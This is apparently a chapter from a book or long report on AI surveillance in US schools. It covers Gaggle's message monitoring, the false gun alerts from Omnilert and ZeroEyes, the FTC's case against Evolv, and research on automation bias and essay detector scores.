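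In August 2023, an eighth-grade girl at Fairview Middle School in Williamson County, Tennessee, was chatting with friends through her school email account. They teased her about her tanned skin and called her Mexican, which she is not. One friend asked what she was doing on Thursday, and she answered, "on Thursday we kill all the Mexico's." The message set off an alert in Gaggle, the school's monitoring software, and police arrested her that morning.

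Her parents say in a lawsuit that staff at a juvenile detention centre strip-searched and questioned her, and that neither parent could speak to her until the next day. She spent the night in a cell. A court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest, 20 days at an alternative school and a psychological evaluation.

Her mother, Lesley Mathis, called the comment wrong and stupid but blamed "stupid, stupid technology" for picking up words without looking at context. The girl did write the words the software flagged, and they are alarming out of context, but the flag was a false positive because she wasn't threatening anyone. An adult who read the earlier messages could have seen this. Mathis later obtained the full transcript (Wadhwani, 2024, *‘You can blame Gov. Bill Lee’*).

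In 2023, after a shooting at a Nashville school, Tennessee began to require schools by law to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately and to expel for a year any student found to have made one. The news organisation ProPublica reports that the Williamson County school board argued in court that it had to suspend the girl and call the police whether or not the threat was serious. But Wadhwani reports that the law defines a threat as something a "reasonable person" could conclude would lead to serious injury or the death of two or more people, so somebody has to consider whether the words were plausible.

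Judge Aleta Trauger took a similar view in November 2024, when she refused to dismiss the whole case. She wrote that the board's reading "leads to absurdity" and that the assessment should have taken into account how implausible it was that a middle-school student would kill all Mexicans. She asked whether the board would also have had to act if the girl had threatened to use a magic spell or a space laser. She found it plausible that the board had violated the students' right to due process, but did not decide whether it had. The suit was still pending in January 2025, and Lurye reported no outcome that August.

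The other student in the lawsuit got into similar trouble, but without any software involved. A classmate accused the 14-year-old boy of saying he had a gun in his backpack and a bomb at home. He denied the accusation. He spent four days in custody and was then put under house arrest, according to Simonson and Riess in *Parents sue Tennessee governor and school district*. According to the lawsuit, his principal told the family, "We don't think of you as a threat," and blamed the governor.

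An 11-year-old in Hamilton County answered yes when another student asked whether he was going to shoot up the school. Administrators said he could come back the next day, but a sheriff's deputy handcuffed him that evening outside a restaurant where his family was celebrating a birthday. ProPublica reports that his school later agreed in a settlement to train staff to report only "valid" threats to the police.

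These cases show that, under Tennessee's law and the way schools and police applied it, a child could be arrested for a careless remark even without monitoring software. But the girl's joke would probably have stayed private without the software, since her friends had little reason to report it. Monitoring exposes many more remarks to such a law. In Tennessee Firefly's *Lawsuit challenges zero tolerance policies for 'threats of mass violence' in schools*, the families' lawyer, Larry Crain, said it was almost as if there were "strict liability for anything involving buzzwords".

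Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, also criticised how the school handled the alert. He told AP that the product is meant to reveal early warning signs so adults can step in before a problem reaches the police. "I wish that was treated as a teachable moment, not a law enforcement moment," he said. Alerts can be used that way, but Gaggle doesn't control what happens after one reaches a school.

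### Lawsuits in Arizona and Kansas

N.M.'s parents sued the Marana district after the family's appeals of his suspension failed. The main legal question is how far a school's authority extends into a student's home. In *Mahanoy v. B. L.* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that schools have very limited power to punish what students say off campus. Dunn thinks this gives N.M. a strong case, and adds that N.M. showed the restraint schools should want by not sending the email.

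The district had warned students that it scans their email and may punish "objectionable" messages. Patterson has argued more broadly for monitoring school devices. He told Bryan and Lurye that if a student makes a threat on one, "the school's going to be held liable", and that students who want free expression should look for it elsewhere. EFF asked the court to rule that using a school laptop or email account does not automatically put a student "on campus". Otherwise, a school's power to punish speech on campus would extend to what students write on school laptops at home.

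The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2025) filed that brief in federal court. In September 2026, Dunn described the case as undecided and before a state trial court.

Nine current and former students, including journalists and artists, sued the Lawrence school district in August 2025, challenging the monitoring itself. They argue that the scanning violated their First Amendment rights to free speech and a free press and their Fourth Amendment protection against unreasonable searches. The LHS Budget (2025), Lawrence High School's student newspaper, reports that the complaint says Gaggle flagged and seized students' art and journalism. Administrators had agreed in 2024 to exempt student journalists to keep their confidential material private, but the plaintiffs say the district never honoured the exemption.

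The district denies that it violated anyone's rights. Its Gaggle contract ended in summer 2025, and it switched to similar software from ManagedMethods without a vote by the school board. When the students found out, they used the Kansas Open Records Act to request contracts and internal messages about the switch, and they waited months for a meaningful response.

In June 2026, Judge Kathryn Vratil ruled that the district had not acted in good faith over those requests, the Lawrence Journal-World reports. She ordered it to release the documents and pay the students more than $113,000 in legal fees and costs. *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit* (Schneider, 2026) reports that a jury trial in the main case is scheduled for January 2027. The fee award concerns only the records, and the court has not yet decided whether the monitoring is constitutional.

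### Evidence on benefits

Districts that use the software say it has saved lives. Officials in Lawrence say Gaggle detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. An anonymous counsellor in Vancouver, who receives three or four student alerts a month, told Bryan and Lurye that the district contacts parents immediately in about half the cases, and that families often had no idea anything was wrong. In the Highline district near Seattle, a middle-school student who may have been a victim of trafficking knew that a staff member was reading the monitored messages and used them to communicate with the school. Susan Enfield, the former superintendent, called it "that student's way of asking for help".

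Some staff also see value in false alarms. Chele Pierce, a counsellor at a Vancouver high school, said that an alert lets her meet a student she may not have met before and "build that relationship". If suicide alerts usually lead to a kind conversation, it may be acceptable for only a third of them to be correct. In Lawrence, ten minutes on each of the 800 nonissues would have taken staff about 133 hours over ten months, which is a small amount of time for reaching even one student at risk. The same 800 alerts would be intolerable if each one led to an arrest or a night in hospital.

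These accounts make it plausible that monitoring has helped particular students. They don't show how often it does, because a student who saw a counsellor because of an alert might otherwise have talked to a friend, a parent or a teacher. School officials told Bryan and Lurye that they don't track how well the technology works.

A 2023 study by RAND, a research organisation, found only "scant evidence" of the software's benefits or risks, and no research that had comprehensively examined how it affects youth suicide prevention. There was still no independent research showing that the software measurably reduced suicide or violence when Bryan and Lurye published their investigation in March 2025. Ray and Boitey (2026), in *AI surveillance in schools raises safety and equity concerns*, a Brookings Institution commentary that deals mostly with other kinds of surveillance, write that schools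 often adopt such tools without evidence that they are reliable. They want vendors to publish error rates and submit to outside testing before a district buys anything.

The benefits are hard to measure partly because suicide is rare. Suppose one student in 10,000 dies by suicide each year. A district the size of Vancouver, with about 22,000 students, would expect roughly two deaths a year, and a fall to one could easily be chance. Among the 6 million students whom Gaggle monitors, the expected number would be 600, and a drop of a fifth would be much too large to be chance. Researchers could look for such a drop by comparing changes in many districts that adopted the software with changes in similar districts that did not. They would also have to allow for other changes, since a district that buys monitoring software may hire counsellors at the same time.

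Benjamin Boudreaux, who co-wrote the RAND study, told Bryan and Lurye that more alerts won't improve suicide prevention in schools that have too few counsellors. Vancouver's latest contract with Gaggle cost $328,036 for three school years, about the cost of employing one more counsellor.

Alerts also do nothing by themselves to solve problems a school already knows about. Nex Benedict, a nonbinary teenager at Owasso High School, died by suicide in 2024 after relentless bullying. The district had used Gaggle since 2016. One death can't show whether the software prevents others, but federal investigators later found that the district had shown "deliberate indifference" to some families' reports of sexual harassment.

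Monitoring may also discourage students from seeking help. The counsellor who valued Gaggle's suicide alerts said students find ways around the software once they know it flags them. Zoe Reiland, a student in Owasso, stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, even questions about her period. Ray and Boitey write that students who feel watched report being less likely to trust adults, and less willing to talk about mental health or a friend in crisis. If that effect is strong enough, monitoring could hide some of the distress it is supposed to reveal. Nobody has measured whether this effect outweighs the cases the software finds.

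Even a correct alert can harm gay and transgender students. At least six students in the Vancouver screenshots had potentially been outed to school officials. The school district in Durham, North Carolina, began a trial of Gaggle in 2021, and surveys found that most staff considered it helpful. But an advocate told the school board that an alert about self-harm had led to a student being outed to an unsupportive family, and a graduate described a classmate whose private disclosure in an assignment had reached school officials. The board voted to stop using Gaggle in 2023, after the district decided that the software was not worth the risk of outing students or damaging their trust in adults.

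## Gun and weapon detection in schools

Weapon detection is for the last minutes before an attack, when somebody has already brought a gun, whereas message monitoring is supposed to warn a school days or weeks ahead. Schools buy two kinds of weapon detection: camera software that looks for guns in plain view, and walk-through scanners that sense objects under clothes and in bags.

### What the cameras and scanners detect

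Gun detection software from companies such as Omnilert and ZeroEyes runs on a school's existing security cameras. Developers train it on large collections of images, including some of people holding guns, and it looks for similar shapes in new footage. In Baltimore County, Maryland, Omnilert's product searches the footage for people and the objects around them, according to The Baltimore Banner, a local news outlet. The product doesn't identify faces. When something resembles a firearm closely enough to pass a threshold, the software raises an alert and a person looks at the image.

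At ZeroEyes, employees with military or police experience review detections and can alert the police as well as the school. At Omnilert, monitoring staff check them first and forward any they can't dismiss. The customer's safety staff then decide whether to call the police (Matthews, 2026, *What is Omnilalert?*). Omnilert also advertises automatic responses, such as locking doors and notifying police. Cameras can't see a gun in a waistband or backpack, so the software can't detect it until somebody takes it out.

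Walk-through scanners are meant to find weapons earlier. The best-known model in schools is Evolv Express. Students walk between two pillars without stopping while sensors measure how the objects they carry disturb an electromagnetic field. Software then tries to tell weapons from phones and keys based on these disturbances. If it flags a student, a guard at the entrance searches the student or their bag.

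That search usually shows whether the alert was correct. If the guard finds a laptop, the student has had a short delay and an unwelcome search. Someone who reviews a camera alert has only a picture, often of a small object far from the lens. If the picture doesn't show clearly whether the object is a weapon, somebody has to go and look, and that may be a police officer with a drawn gun.

### Kenwood High School, October 20, 2025

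On a Monday evening in October 2025, Taki Allen, 16, waited with three friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County for a ride home from football practice. He had a bag of Doritos that his coach had given him. The times below come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues an alert for review |
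| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police department liaison review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives |

By then the police were responding to "a suspicious person with a weapon". No one had established that anybody had a weapon, and the people responsible for deciding whether there was a threat had concluded 17 minutes earlier that there was none.

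Body-camera footage shows officers approaching the students with guns drawn and handcuffing them, according to WCBM's *Students sue Baltimore Co. schools and AI company* (2026). Allen told The Baltimore Banner that police bent him over the hood of a car, searched him, and found only the chip bag. He later recalled wondering, "am I gonna die or are they gonna kill me".

Under the district's procedure, the safety office validates or cancels each alert and calls the police only about those it validates. Principals and other staff receive the same notifications only "for awareness purposes", and an administrator with a concern is expected to contact the central office. The principal, Catherine Smith, did not know that the safety office had already canceled this alert. She reported it to the resource officer, who called the precinct because it was after school hours.

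### The inspector general's findings

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated after several people complained about the system, and it reported its findings in November 2025. The Baltimore Banner gives the fullest account of them.

Fifteen people received the Kenwood alert, five from the school system and ten from the police department. Smith followed the link in a text message to the video and paused it to zoom in. The investigators found that zooming in on a phone "could cause the user to overlook the cancellation text message". Smith told them she noticed the cancellation only after watching the video, trying to reach safety staff, and hearing from police that they had cleared the school grounds.

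The cancellation was therefore a separate message, which someone studying the picture of a possible gun could easily miss. Omnilert says everyone who received the alert was also notified when the safety staff cancelled it. If so, while officers were driving to the school, up to ten of their colleagues in the police department had the information that would have stopped the response.

District officials told the investigators that administrators had received in-person training before the system went live. The investigators couldn't verify this because nobody supplied attendance logs. They found that the district had held only a few meetings about the alerts and had given no one individual training. They recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, have staff view them in Omnilert's app instead of in text messages, and train executive staff and police twice a year.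 The district said it would adopt the recommendations and had retrained all administrators and its police partners that November.

The investigators found that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects its software first flagged. Thousands of alerts still reached the district between November 2023 and November 2025, and fewer than 1% required anyone to notify the police.

Together, these figures mean that fewer than one in 2,500 of the software's original flags warranted a call to the police (4% of 1% is 0.04%). If 3,000 alerts reached the district, the software would have flagged about 75,000 objects in two years, and fewer than 30 would have needed police. The earlier camera example assumed that reviewers stop 99% of false alerts. Omnilert's monitoring stopped a somewhat smaller share, which left the district's own staff with many more to dismiss.

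The students' lawsuit describes the same figure as a false-positive rate of more than 99%. That overstates it, because an alert can be correct about the object and still require no police. Matthews notes that some of the alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look, and an alert for an officer's own gun would also be correct. The figure is also a share of alerts, like the Lawrence figure for Gaggle, whereas a false-positive rate is a share of all the harmless objects on camera. Still, given the count, anyone in Baltimore County who received an alert and knew nothing else should have thought the police were very unlikely to be needed.

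### What the software reacted to, and the question of race

Omnilert and the inspector general explain the error a little differently. A company spokesman blamed unusual lighting, the colours of the bag and the way Allen was holding it, according to Security Sales & Integration's *Doritos Mistaken for Gun by Baltimore, Maryland High School*. The inspector general put more weight on the position of Allen's hand, which was near his hip or pocket and held an angled item that extended slightly beyond his fingers, as people often carry phones, wallets and snacks. When police showed Allen the image, he disagreed that the bag looked like a gun.

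Allen is Black, as are his three friends. Some complaints to the inspector general alleged that the software targets students of colour and disadvantaged students more than others. The investigators concluded that it "did not show any bias", since it analyses a moving object and doesn't use a person's race or gender.

That reasoning only rules out a program that uses race as an input. A program that isn't given a person's race can still make more mistakes about some people than others, for instance if it has more trouble telling a dark object from a dark hand in poor light. Testing for this would require comparing false alerts for students with different skin tones who spent similar amounts of time on camera. Press accounts of the investigation describe no such comparison. One alert can't show whether the program makes more mistakes about some groups, just as Robin Pocornie's failed logins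 couldn't show this for exam software.

Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, said after the report came out that he still believed racial bias had played a part. He doubted that the technology works fairly on dark-skinned people. He also asked whether the principal would have alerted the authorities if the boys had been white, which no one could learn by testing the software. Davis said Allen was in therapy and avoided the benches where the police had found him.

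### Allen v. Omnilert

The four students sued on November 17, 2026, in the Circuit Court for Baltimore County. The defendants are Omnilert, the county, its board of education, and individual school and police officials. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students together with two law firms, sets out their side of the case in *Omnilert Litigation*. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

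The students allege that the software put the probability of a gun at 90%, and that Omnilert's reviewers missed the mistake and forwarded the picture. Like the "98% AI" score on an essay, the 90% may not be a sound probability. Fewer than one in a hundred of the district's alerts required the police, which is a reason to doubt the figure. But nobody has published the scores of the other alerts, so there is no way to check how often a 90% alert is right.

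According to the complaint, Smith took a screenshot of the original footage more than ten minutes after the cancellation and sent it to the resource officer without checking whether the alert was still active. The officer forwarded it to the police. Because a screenshot does not update, it would not have shown that the alert had been cancelled.

The students say six cruisers then surrounded them and many of the officers drew guns, according to Raw Story's *Cops swarmed teens with guns drawn after AI mistook Doritos* (2026), a reprint of a Maryland Matters article. They say one officer told them afterwards that "AI is not the best", another muttered about "stupid AI cameras", and a third thanked them for not running away, which "would have been a real problem". The complaint reproduces a text message in which Smith told colleagues that a patrol car had come through and "It was a bag of chips",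 followed by four laughing emojis.

If the quotations are accurate, at least some officers already thought poorly of the system or very quickly came to that view. That matters legally because the students claim an unreasonable search and seizure. They argue that the officers needed their own reason to suspect these particular people.

The complaint also accuses school officials of deploying the technology "with no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts" (quoted in Griffith, 2026, *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips*). Taken literally, that accusation is hard to reconcile with the district's review procedure, which worked within two minutes. But the procedure depended on every recipient noticing the result, and the inspector general found that it allowed cancelled alerts to reach the police as if they were active threats.

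In *A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held* (Eberhart, 2026), Michele Gilman, a law professor at the University of Baltimore, says the students' lawyers must prove a direct link between Omnilert's product and the harm. The cancellation makes this difficult, because Omnilert sent the alert for review and the reviewers rejected it well before anyone called the precinct. But Gilman thinks the later actions of school and police officials don't necessarily erase any negligence by the company. The inspector general's remark about zooming helps the students because it connects the way people viewed the alert with the principal's mistake.

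The students also rely on the company's marketing. According to Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026), a blog post that summarises a Guardian article, the complaint quotes a claim that the system can tell guns from "cell phones, hand tools, common office objects and more". A product can often tell guns from such objects and still make thousands of mistakes across several thousand cameras, so the students may need to show that customers understood the claim as a promise of greater accuracy.

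The students want compensatory and punitive damages. They also ask the court to bar the county and its schools from using Omnilert or similar systems until there are adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff.

Omnilert responded to the lawsuit by apologizing and saying that what happened to the students "should not have happened", but it defended the system's design. It told a local television station that the system sends anything that could be a firearm to trained people "because missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome". It cited the quick cancellation as proof that human review matters. This fairly describes the review by the district's safety staff, but the students say Omnilert's employees had looked at the same picture first and let it through. The district and the police declined to comment on pending litigation. Both had acknowledged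 in 2025 that staff needed reminding of the procedures.

### The clarinet in Oviedo

At Kenwood, reviewers caught the mistake, but others acted on the alert anyway. In December 2025, review failed to stop a false alert at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida. The Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025) reconstructs the case from the police report.

The school went into lockdown after ZeroEyes flagged a student's clarinet as a suspected weapon. ZeroEyes had alerted police to a man in camouflage inside the building, with a "suspected weapon pointed down the hallway". He seemed to be holding it like a rifle, with the end against his shoulder. An officer searched classrooms but didn't find the man or hear any commotion. Dispatchers then looked at the image more closely and told the officer that the rifle might be a band instrument. The officer went to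 the band room, where students were hiding, and found a boy in a military costume with a clarinet. He had dressed as a character from the film *Red One* for a Christmas-themed dress-up day.

ZeroEyes doesn't regard this as a mistake. Its co-founder Sam Alaimo said the boy strongly resembled "a shooter about to do something bad", and it was better to send police than not to. He said school and police officials want the alert "if you have a fraction of a doubt".

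A simple calculation shows when that policy makes sense. Let p be the chance that an alert is real, m the harm that follows if nobody responds to a real gun, and c the harm of sending armed police to an innocent student. Sending them does less harm on average when

$$p > \frac{c}{c + m}$$

If ignoring a real gun is 1,000 times as harmful as sending police to a false alarm, police should respond whenever the chance of a gun is above about 0.1%.

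The result depends heavily on c and m. Part of c is the chance that an officer shoots a student who reaches for a pocket or runs. Only the harm that an early response would prevent should count toward m, and that is less than the total harm of a shooting. With a ratio of 1,000, the formula could also justify a policy few districts would accept, sending armed officers to many of Baltimore County's thousands of alerts even though fewer than one in a hundred needed them.

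The formula also compares only sending police immediately with doing nothing, and omits the option of checking the image again. In Oviedo, a closer look suggested a musical instrument while the officer was still searching. Dispatchers passed on their doubt in time, and the officer questioned the boy and took no further action. In Baltimore County, three people needed about two minutes to decide that there was no gun. A delay of that length could be dangerous if the gun is real, but a school can lock doors in the meantime, and police can set off while reviewers keep looking, provided that any doubt reaches the officers before they meet the student.

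Chad Marlow, a policy lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union who has studied school security systems, doubts that human review can do much under such pressure. A reviewer who gets a computer alert for a gun and believes that seconds may be critical "is going to err on the side of saying it's a weapon", he told the Post. The reviewer may also be following company policy, if Alaimo's account of what customers want is right. In that case, review removes only the obvious errors and leaves anything that could conceivably be a rifle.

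The principal's letter to families said there had been no threat to the campus, but asked them to talk to their children about "the dangers of pretending to have a weapon" at school. According to the police report, the boy said he hadn't known he was holding the clarinet in a way that would set off an alert. The software had interpreted his posture as that of someone holding a weapon, and the letter treated this as his intention, even after everyone knew he had been holding a clarinet.

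ZeroEyes had already caused a false alarm at a school in 2023, when a high school in Clute, Texas, locked down after the company wrongly reported a person with a rifle. Amanda Klinger, of the Educator's School Safety Network, warned that repeated false reports can cause "alarm fatigue", in which people respond less seriously to each new alert, including one for a real emergency. Counting the students frightened by false alerts would not measure this harm.

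### The gun that Omnilert missed in Nashville

On January 22, 2025, a 17-year-old student opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee. He killed Josselin Corea Escalante, who was 16, and injured others before killing himself. The school's Omnilert system did not detect his handgun.

GZERO Media's *An AI weapon detection system failed in Nashville* reports that Omnilert's chief executive attributed the miss to the shooter's position relative to the cameras. The system raised alerts afterwards, when police arrived with their guns drawn. WPLN's *He survived the Antioch High shooting* reports that Antonyous Henin, a student injured in the attack, later argued in a lawsuit that these alerts showed the system "was fully functional". The alerts are good evidence that the software was running and could recognise a gun in clear view, but this can be of little help if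 no camera has a clear view of the attacker's gun before the shooting starts.

Schools tolerate false alerts because they fear a case like this one. But a lower threshold helps only when a camera has captured the gun and the software has given it a low score. If the handgun was out of view or covered too few pixels to be recognizable, lowering Omnilert's threshold could have produced many more false alerts without detecting it. Better camera coverage might have helped. The Nashville district has since extended Omnilert to more of its cameras and installed a second detection system in every middle and high school, according to WPLN. If new cameras produce false alerts at the same rate as the old ones, doubling the number of cameras also doubles the number of false alerts that someone has to review.

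Henin sued Omnilert and System Integrations, the company that installed and maintained the system, on May 1, 2026, according to NewsChannel 5's *Tennessee student injured in Antioch High School shooting sues gun detection company*. He alleges that Omnilert did not adequately disclose how camera placement, lighting, distance and weapon visibility limit what the software can detect. SecurityInfoWatch's *Legal Brief* calls the case one of the first major legal challenges to AI gun detection in American schools.

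Omnilert faces two lawsuits, one over a gun its system missed and the other over a false detection. Changing the system's detection threshold could not have avoided both. Telling customers plainly about both kinds of error would have addressed part of each complaint. Adrienne Battle, the director of Nashville's public schools, said after the shooting that no system is certain to detect everything a person may be carrying.

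### Evolv and the Federal Trade Commission

In 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers from deceptive business practices, filed a complaint against the scanner company Evolv. The complaint is the clearest official challenge to a weapon-detection company's accuracy claims. School systems made up half of Evolv's business, and its Express scanners were in more than 800 schools in 40 states.

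Evolv advertised that its scanners would detect all weapons and ignore harmless personal items, so students would not have to empty their pockets. It also said the scanners were more accurate than metal detectors and could cut labour costs by 70%. The FTC alleged that these claims were false or misleading, and that scanners in several schools had missed weapons while flagging laptops, binders and water bottles.

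In October 2022, a student took a seven-inch knife past an Evolv scanner, and somebody used it to stab another student. School officials then raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. The FTC's announcement doesn't define that rate, but it most likely means that half of the people who walked through set off a false alarm, since a scanner would be remarkably precise if half its alarms were correct. In a school of 1,000 students, that would mean about 500 needless searches every morning. With four guards each taking 30 seconds per search, the queue would take more than an hour to clear, eliminating the promised savings on staff.

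Scanners have trouble telling knives from school supplies because many supplies contain about as much metal as a knife. In 2023, Evolv introduced a more sensitive setting to find more knives. The company told customers that the setting would still miss some, cause more false alarms and might require extra staff. It suggested using conveyor belts and other ways to pass harmless items around the scanner. The FTC pointed out that this makes an Evolv entrance work much like one with an ordinary, cheaper metal detector.

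The commissioners voted 5–0 to file the case with a proposed settlement, which needed a judge's signature to become legally binding. The settlement required Evolv to let certain schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023. It also barred the company from misrepresenting what its scanners detect, their false alarm rates, or their test results. It did not ban the scanners or set a minimum accuracy.

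Schools have continued to use Evolv. In October 2025, Parker and Pryce reported in The Baltimore Sun that Baltimore's city school system, which is separate from the county's, had a $5.5 million contract with Evolv. After the Kenwood incident, City Councilman Mark Conway said he would introduce a resolution for oversight hearings on such systems.

### Independent evidence on effectiveness

No independent study appears to have measured how many visible guns these camera systems detect in working schools, or whether schools that use them have fewer shootings. David Riedman, who founded the K-12 School Shooting Database, calls them "unproven technologies that are marketed as providing a lot of certainty and security". ZeroEyes employed Riedman briefly in 2023 and says it terminated his employment. That is a reason to look for evidence beyond his opinion, but the published record supports calling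 the technologies "unproven".

Most of the favourable evidence comes from sellers and customers. ZeroEyes says its product has detected more than 1,000 weapons in three years. That figure would be more useful with the number of false alerts, the number of guns missed, and the share of the detected weapons that belonged to someone who meant harm. In Baltimore County, councilman Julian Jones said school and police officials had shown him cases in which Omnilert "captured valuable information that helped prevent bad outcomes", but the joint statement that quotes him doesn't describe any of those cases.

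The Maryland inspector general's count is the best outside evidence on alerts in a large district, but it includes only what the software flagged, so it leaves out any gun the cameras missed. Cameras missed a gun in Nashville, but a single case can't establish a detection rate.

A district could measure its software's detection rate without waiting for an attack. After hours, with police informed, a tester could carry a replica gun past 100 randomly chosen cameras, at different distances and in different light. If the software caught 60 of the 100, its true detection rate on such passes would probably lie between 50% and 70%. The test would also show which corridors the software can't cover. ZeroEyes held a live demonstration at a high school in Oviedo in 2021, and the district's safety director said he was very pleased with the technology. A demonstration can show that the product works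 under chosen conditions, but a fair estimate for the whole building requires choosing the cameras at random.

Testers can't measure the effect on deaths in this way. A detector can save lives only if it spots a gun in view before somebody would have raised the alarm anyway, and if people use the extra time well. At Kenwood, the first officer arrived six minutes after the principal's report. If that response time is typical, an early alert would help mainly by getting students behind locked doors, so a trial should time the lockdown as well as the police's arrival.

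## Why people treat a flag as an established fact

Most companies that sell these systems say that people make the final decision, so students' safety depends on whether those people notice when the software is wrong. Psychologists have tested this since the 1990s, at first with flight controls, and distinguish two forms of automation bias. An error of commission is acting on a wrong alert despite contrary evidence, as when a teacher marks down a flagged essay even though the drafts show honest work. An error of omission is missing a problem because no alert pointed it out, as when a guard stops watching a corridor because the gun-detection software hasn't raised an alert.

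### The founding experiments

The psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier ran many of the first experiments in a research programme for NASA. Skitka describes one of them in *Automation*. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights, steering with a joystick while they watched gauges and a map. Half had a computer aid that announced events and gave instructions for responding, but it failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18.

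On six other occasions, the aid gave a wrong instruction. The students knew that it could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. They still followed an average of 3.92 of the six, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

On average, the students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing about 82% when it was right 94% of the time. Simply telling teachers that a detector makes mistakes may therefore achieve little. But the aid did help: students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it.

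A second experiment, with 144 students, tested several ways to prevent the errors. Some students worked in pairs, some learned that they must check every instruction, and half saw the word "Verify" beside each one. None of this significantly reduced either kind of error. Teaching students about automation bias lowered the average number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59, but did not reduce the number of unannounced events they overlooked.

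*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, explains that such lapses occur because people monitor an automated system less well when other tasks compete for their attention, as the joystick task did in Skitka's experiments. An instructor with a hundred essays to mark faces similar demands on attention.

### Experiments with AI advice

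Wrong advice can badly mislead experts too. The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside what they believed were an AI's suggestions. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

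Other experiments found much smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than a quarter of a sample. Wrong AI advice led them to abandon a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, while correct advice led them to correct a mistake in 29. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 1,592 members of the public followed wrong AI advice in 9% of trials. They and cadets at the US Military Academy both rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice.

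This difference may be partly due to when people saw the AI's answer. The pathologists and the public gave their own answers first, whereas the radiologists saw the AI's suggestion from the start. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites earlier research in which people relied less on AI when they had to decide first. The tasks also differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, a teacher who opens an essay with an AI score beside it sees the AI's answer from the start, as the radiologists did.

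Expertise and motivation probably matter too. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four that found no bias all used experts on tasks from their own work, while five of the nine that found it used paid online workers with no stake in the answer. Teachers have a stake in their students' work, but few are experts at recognising AI writing, and even the admissions officers described earlier were only moderately good at it.

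### What teachers and markers do

The largest experiment with teachers used wrong marks, which, like flags, give a ready-made judgement of a student. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers an exercise, a checklist of its right and wrong answers, and a mark of 5 out of 10, labelled as coming from either a colleague or an AI grader. According to the checklist, the work deserved 8 in one version and 2 in the other.

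When the mark of 5 was too harsh, teachers' own marks were off by an average of 1.4 points if they thought a colleague had given it and 1.6 points if they thought an AI had. After statistical adjustment, the AI label increased the error by 22%. When the 5 was too generous, the label made no significant difference.

Teachers had trouble overruling a harsh mark, whoever they thought had given it. This is worrying because a misconduct flag is also an unfavourable judgement. The AI label added only about 0.3 points out of ten to their error, most of which was there even when they thought a colleague had given the mark.

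Distrust of AI did not protect students either. Teachers deferred to the AI more than to a colleague, even though they rated it less competent and less fair. *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026) quotes Megalokonomou as saying that "distrust didn't make them more vigilant". The researchers suggest that the AI's harshness made it seem competent. That explanation is uncertain, because they asked about competence only after the marking, and teachers who saw the harsh mark still rated the AI below a colleague.

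In spring 2023, Perkins et al. studied what markers do with a real detector's output. They planted 22 papers written by GPT-4 among 963 genuine ones and told the 15 markers that some papers were fake. The markers could see Turnitin's AI score for each paper. Turnitin detected AI text in 20 of the 22, but the markers reported only 12.

The markers' reports followed the scores closely. They reported eight of the nine planted papers that scored above 75%, four of the 11 that scored between 4% and 75%, and neither of the two that scored zero. Three of the four reports in the middle group came from markers who had recognised the paper as part of the experiment. The markers may have relied on the scores, or the high-scoring papers may have read more like machine writing. To tell which, the researchers would have needed a second group of markers who could not see the scores.

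The Cheat Sheet's *New Research*, a newsletter article that defends detectors, argues that the low reporting rate undercuts the idea that false positives ruin students' lives. Markers dismissed some high scores, including one of 100%, because they believed the work was genuine. But an honest student with a false score of 90% would have little reason to feel safe, since markers reported nearly every planted paper that scored above 75%. They also reported some genuine students, but the university kept the number confidential, so readers cannot calculate a rate of false accusations from the experiment.

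There is less evidence about security reviewers. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* notes that only a few studies had examined automated alerts in baggage screening, even though the job is long established and its staff are trained. School administrators who check gun alerts on their phones have less training than airport screeners, and researchers know even less about them.

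### Percentages that look like probabilities of guilt

A score such as 64% looks like a measurement, but its meaning depends on the product. Turnitin's percentage is the share of the text it flags as AI-written, while GPTZero's is the probability that the text is AI-written. A teacher used to Turnitin could easily take a 40% from GPTZero to mean that AI wrote two-fifths of the essay. GPTZero's chief executive, Edward Tian, says any score under 50% means the text is more likely human.

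The mistake can also help a student who cheated. GPT-4 wrote all of the text in the papers that Perkins et al. planted, but Turnitin's average score was only 54.8%. The researchers suggest that some markers interpreted a low score as a false positive or as a small, acceptable amount of AI use.

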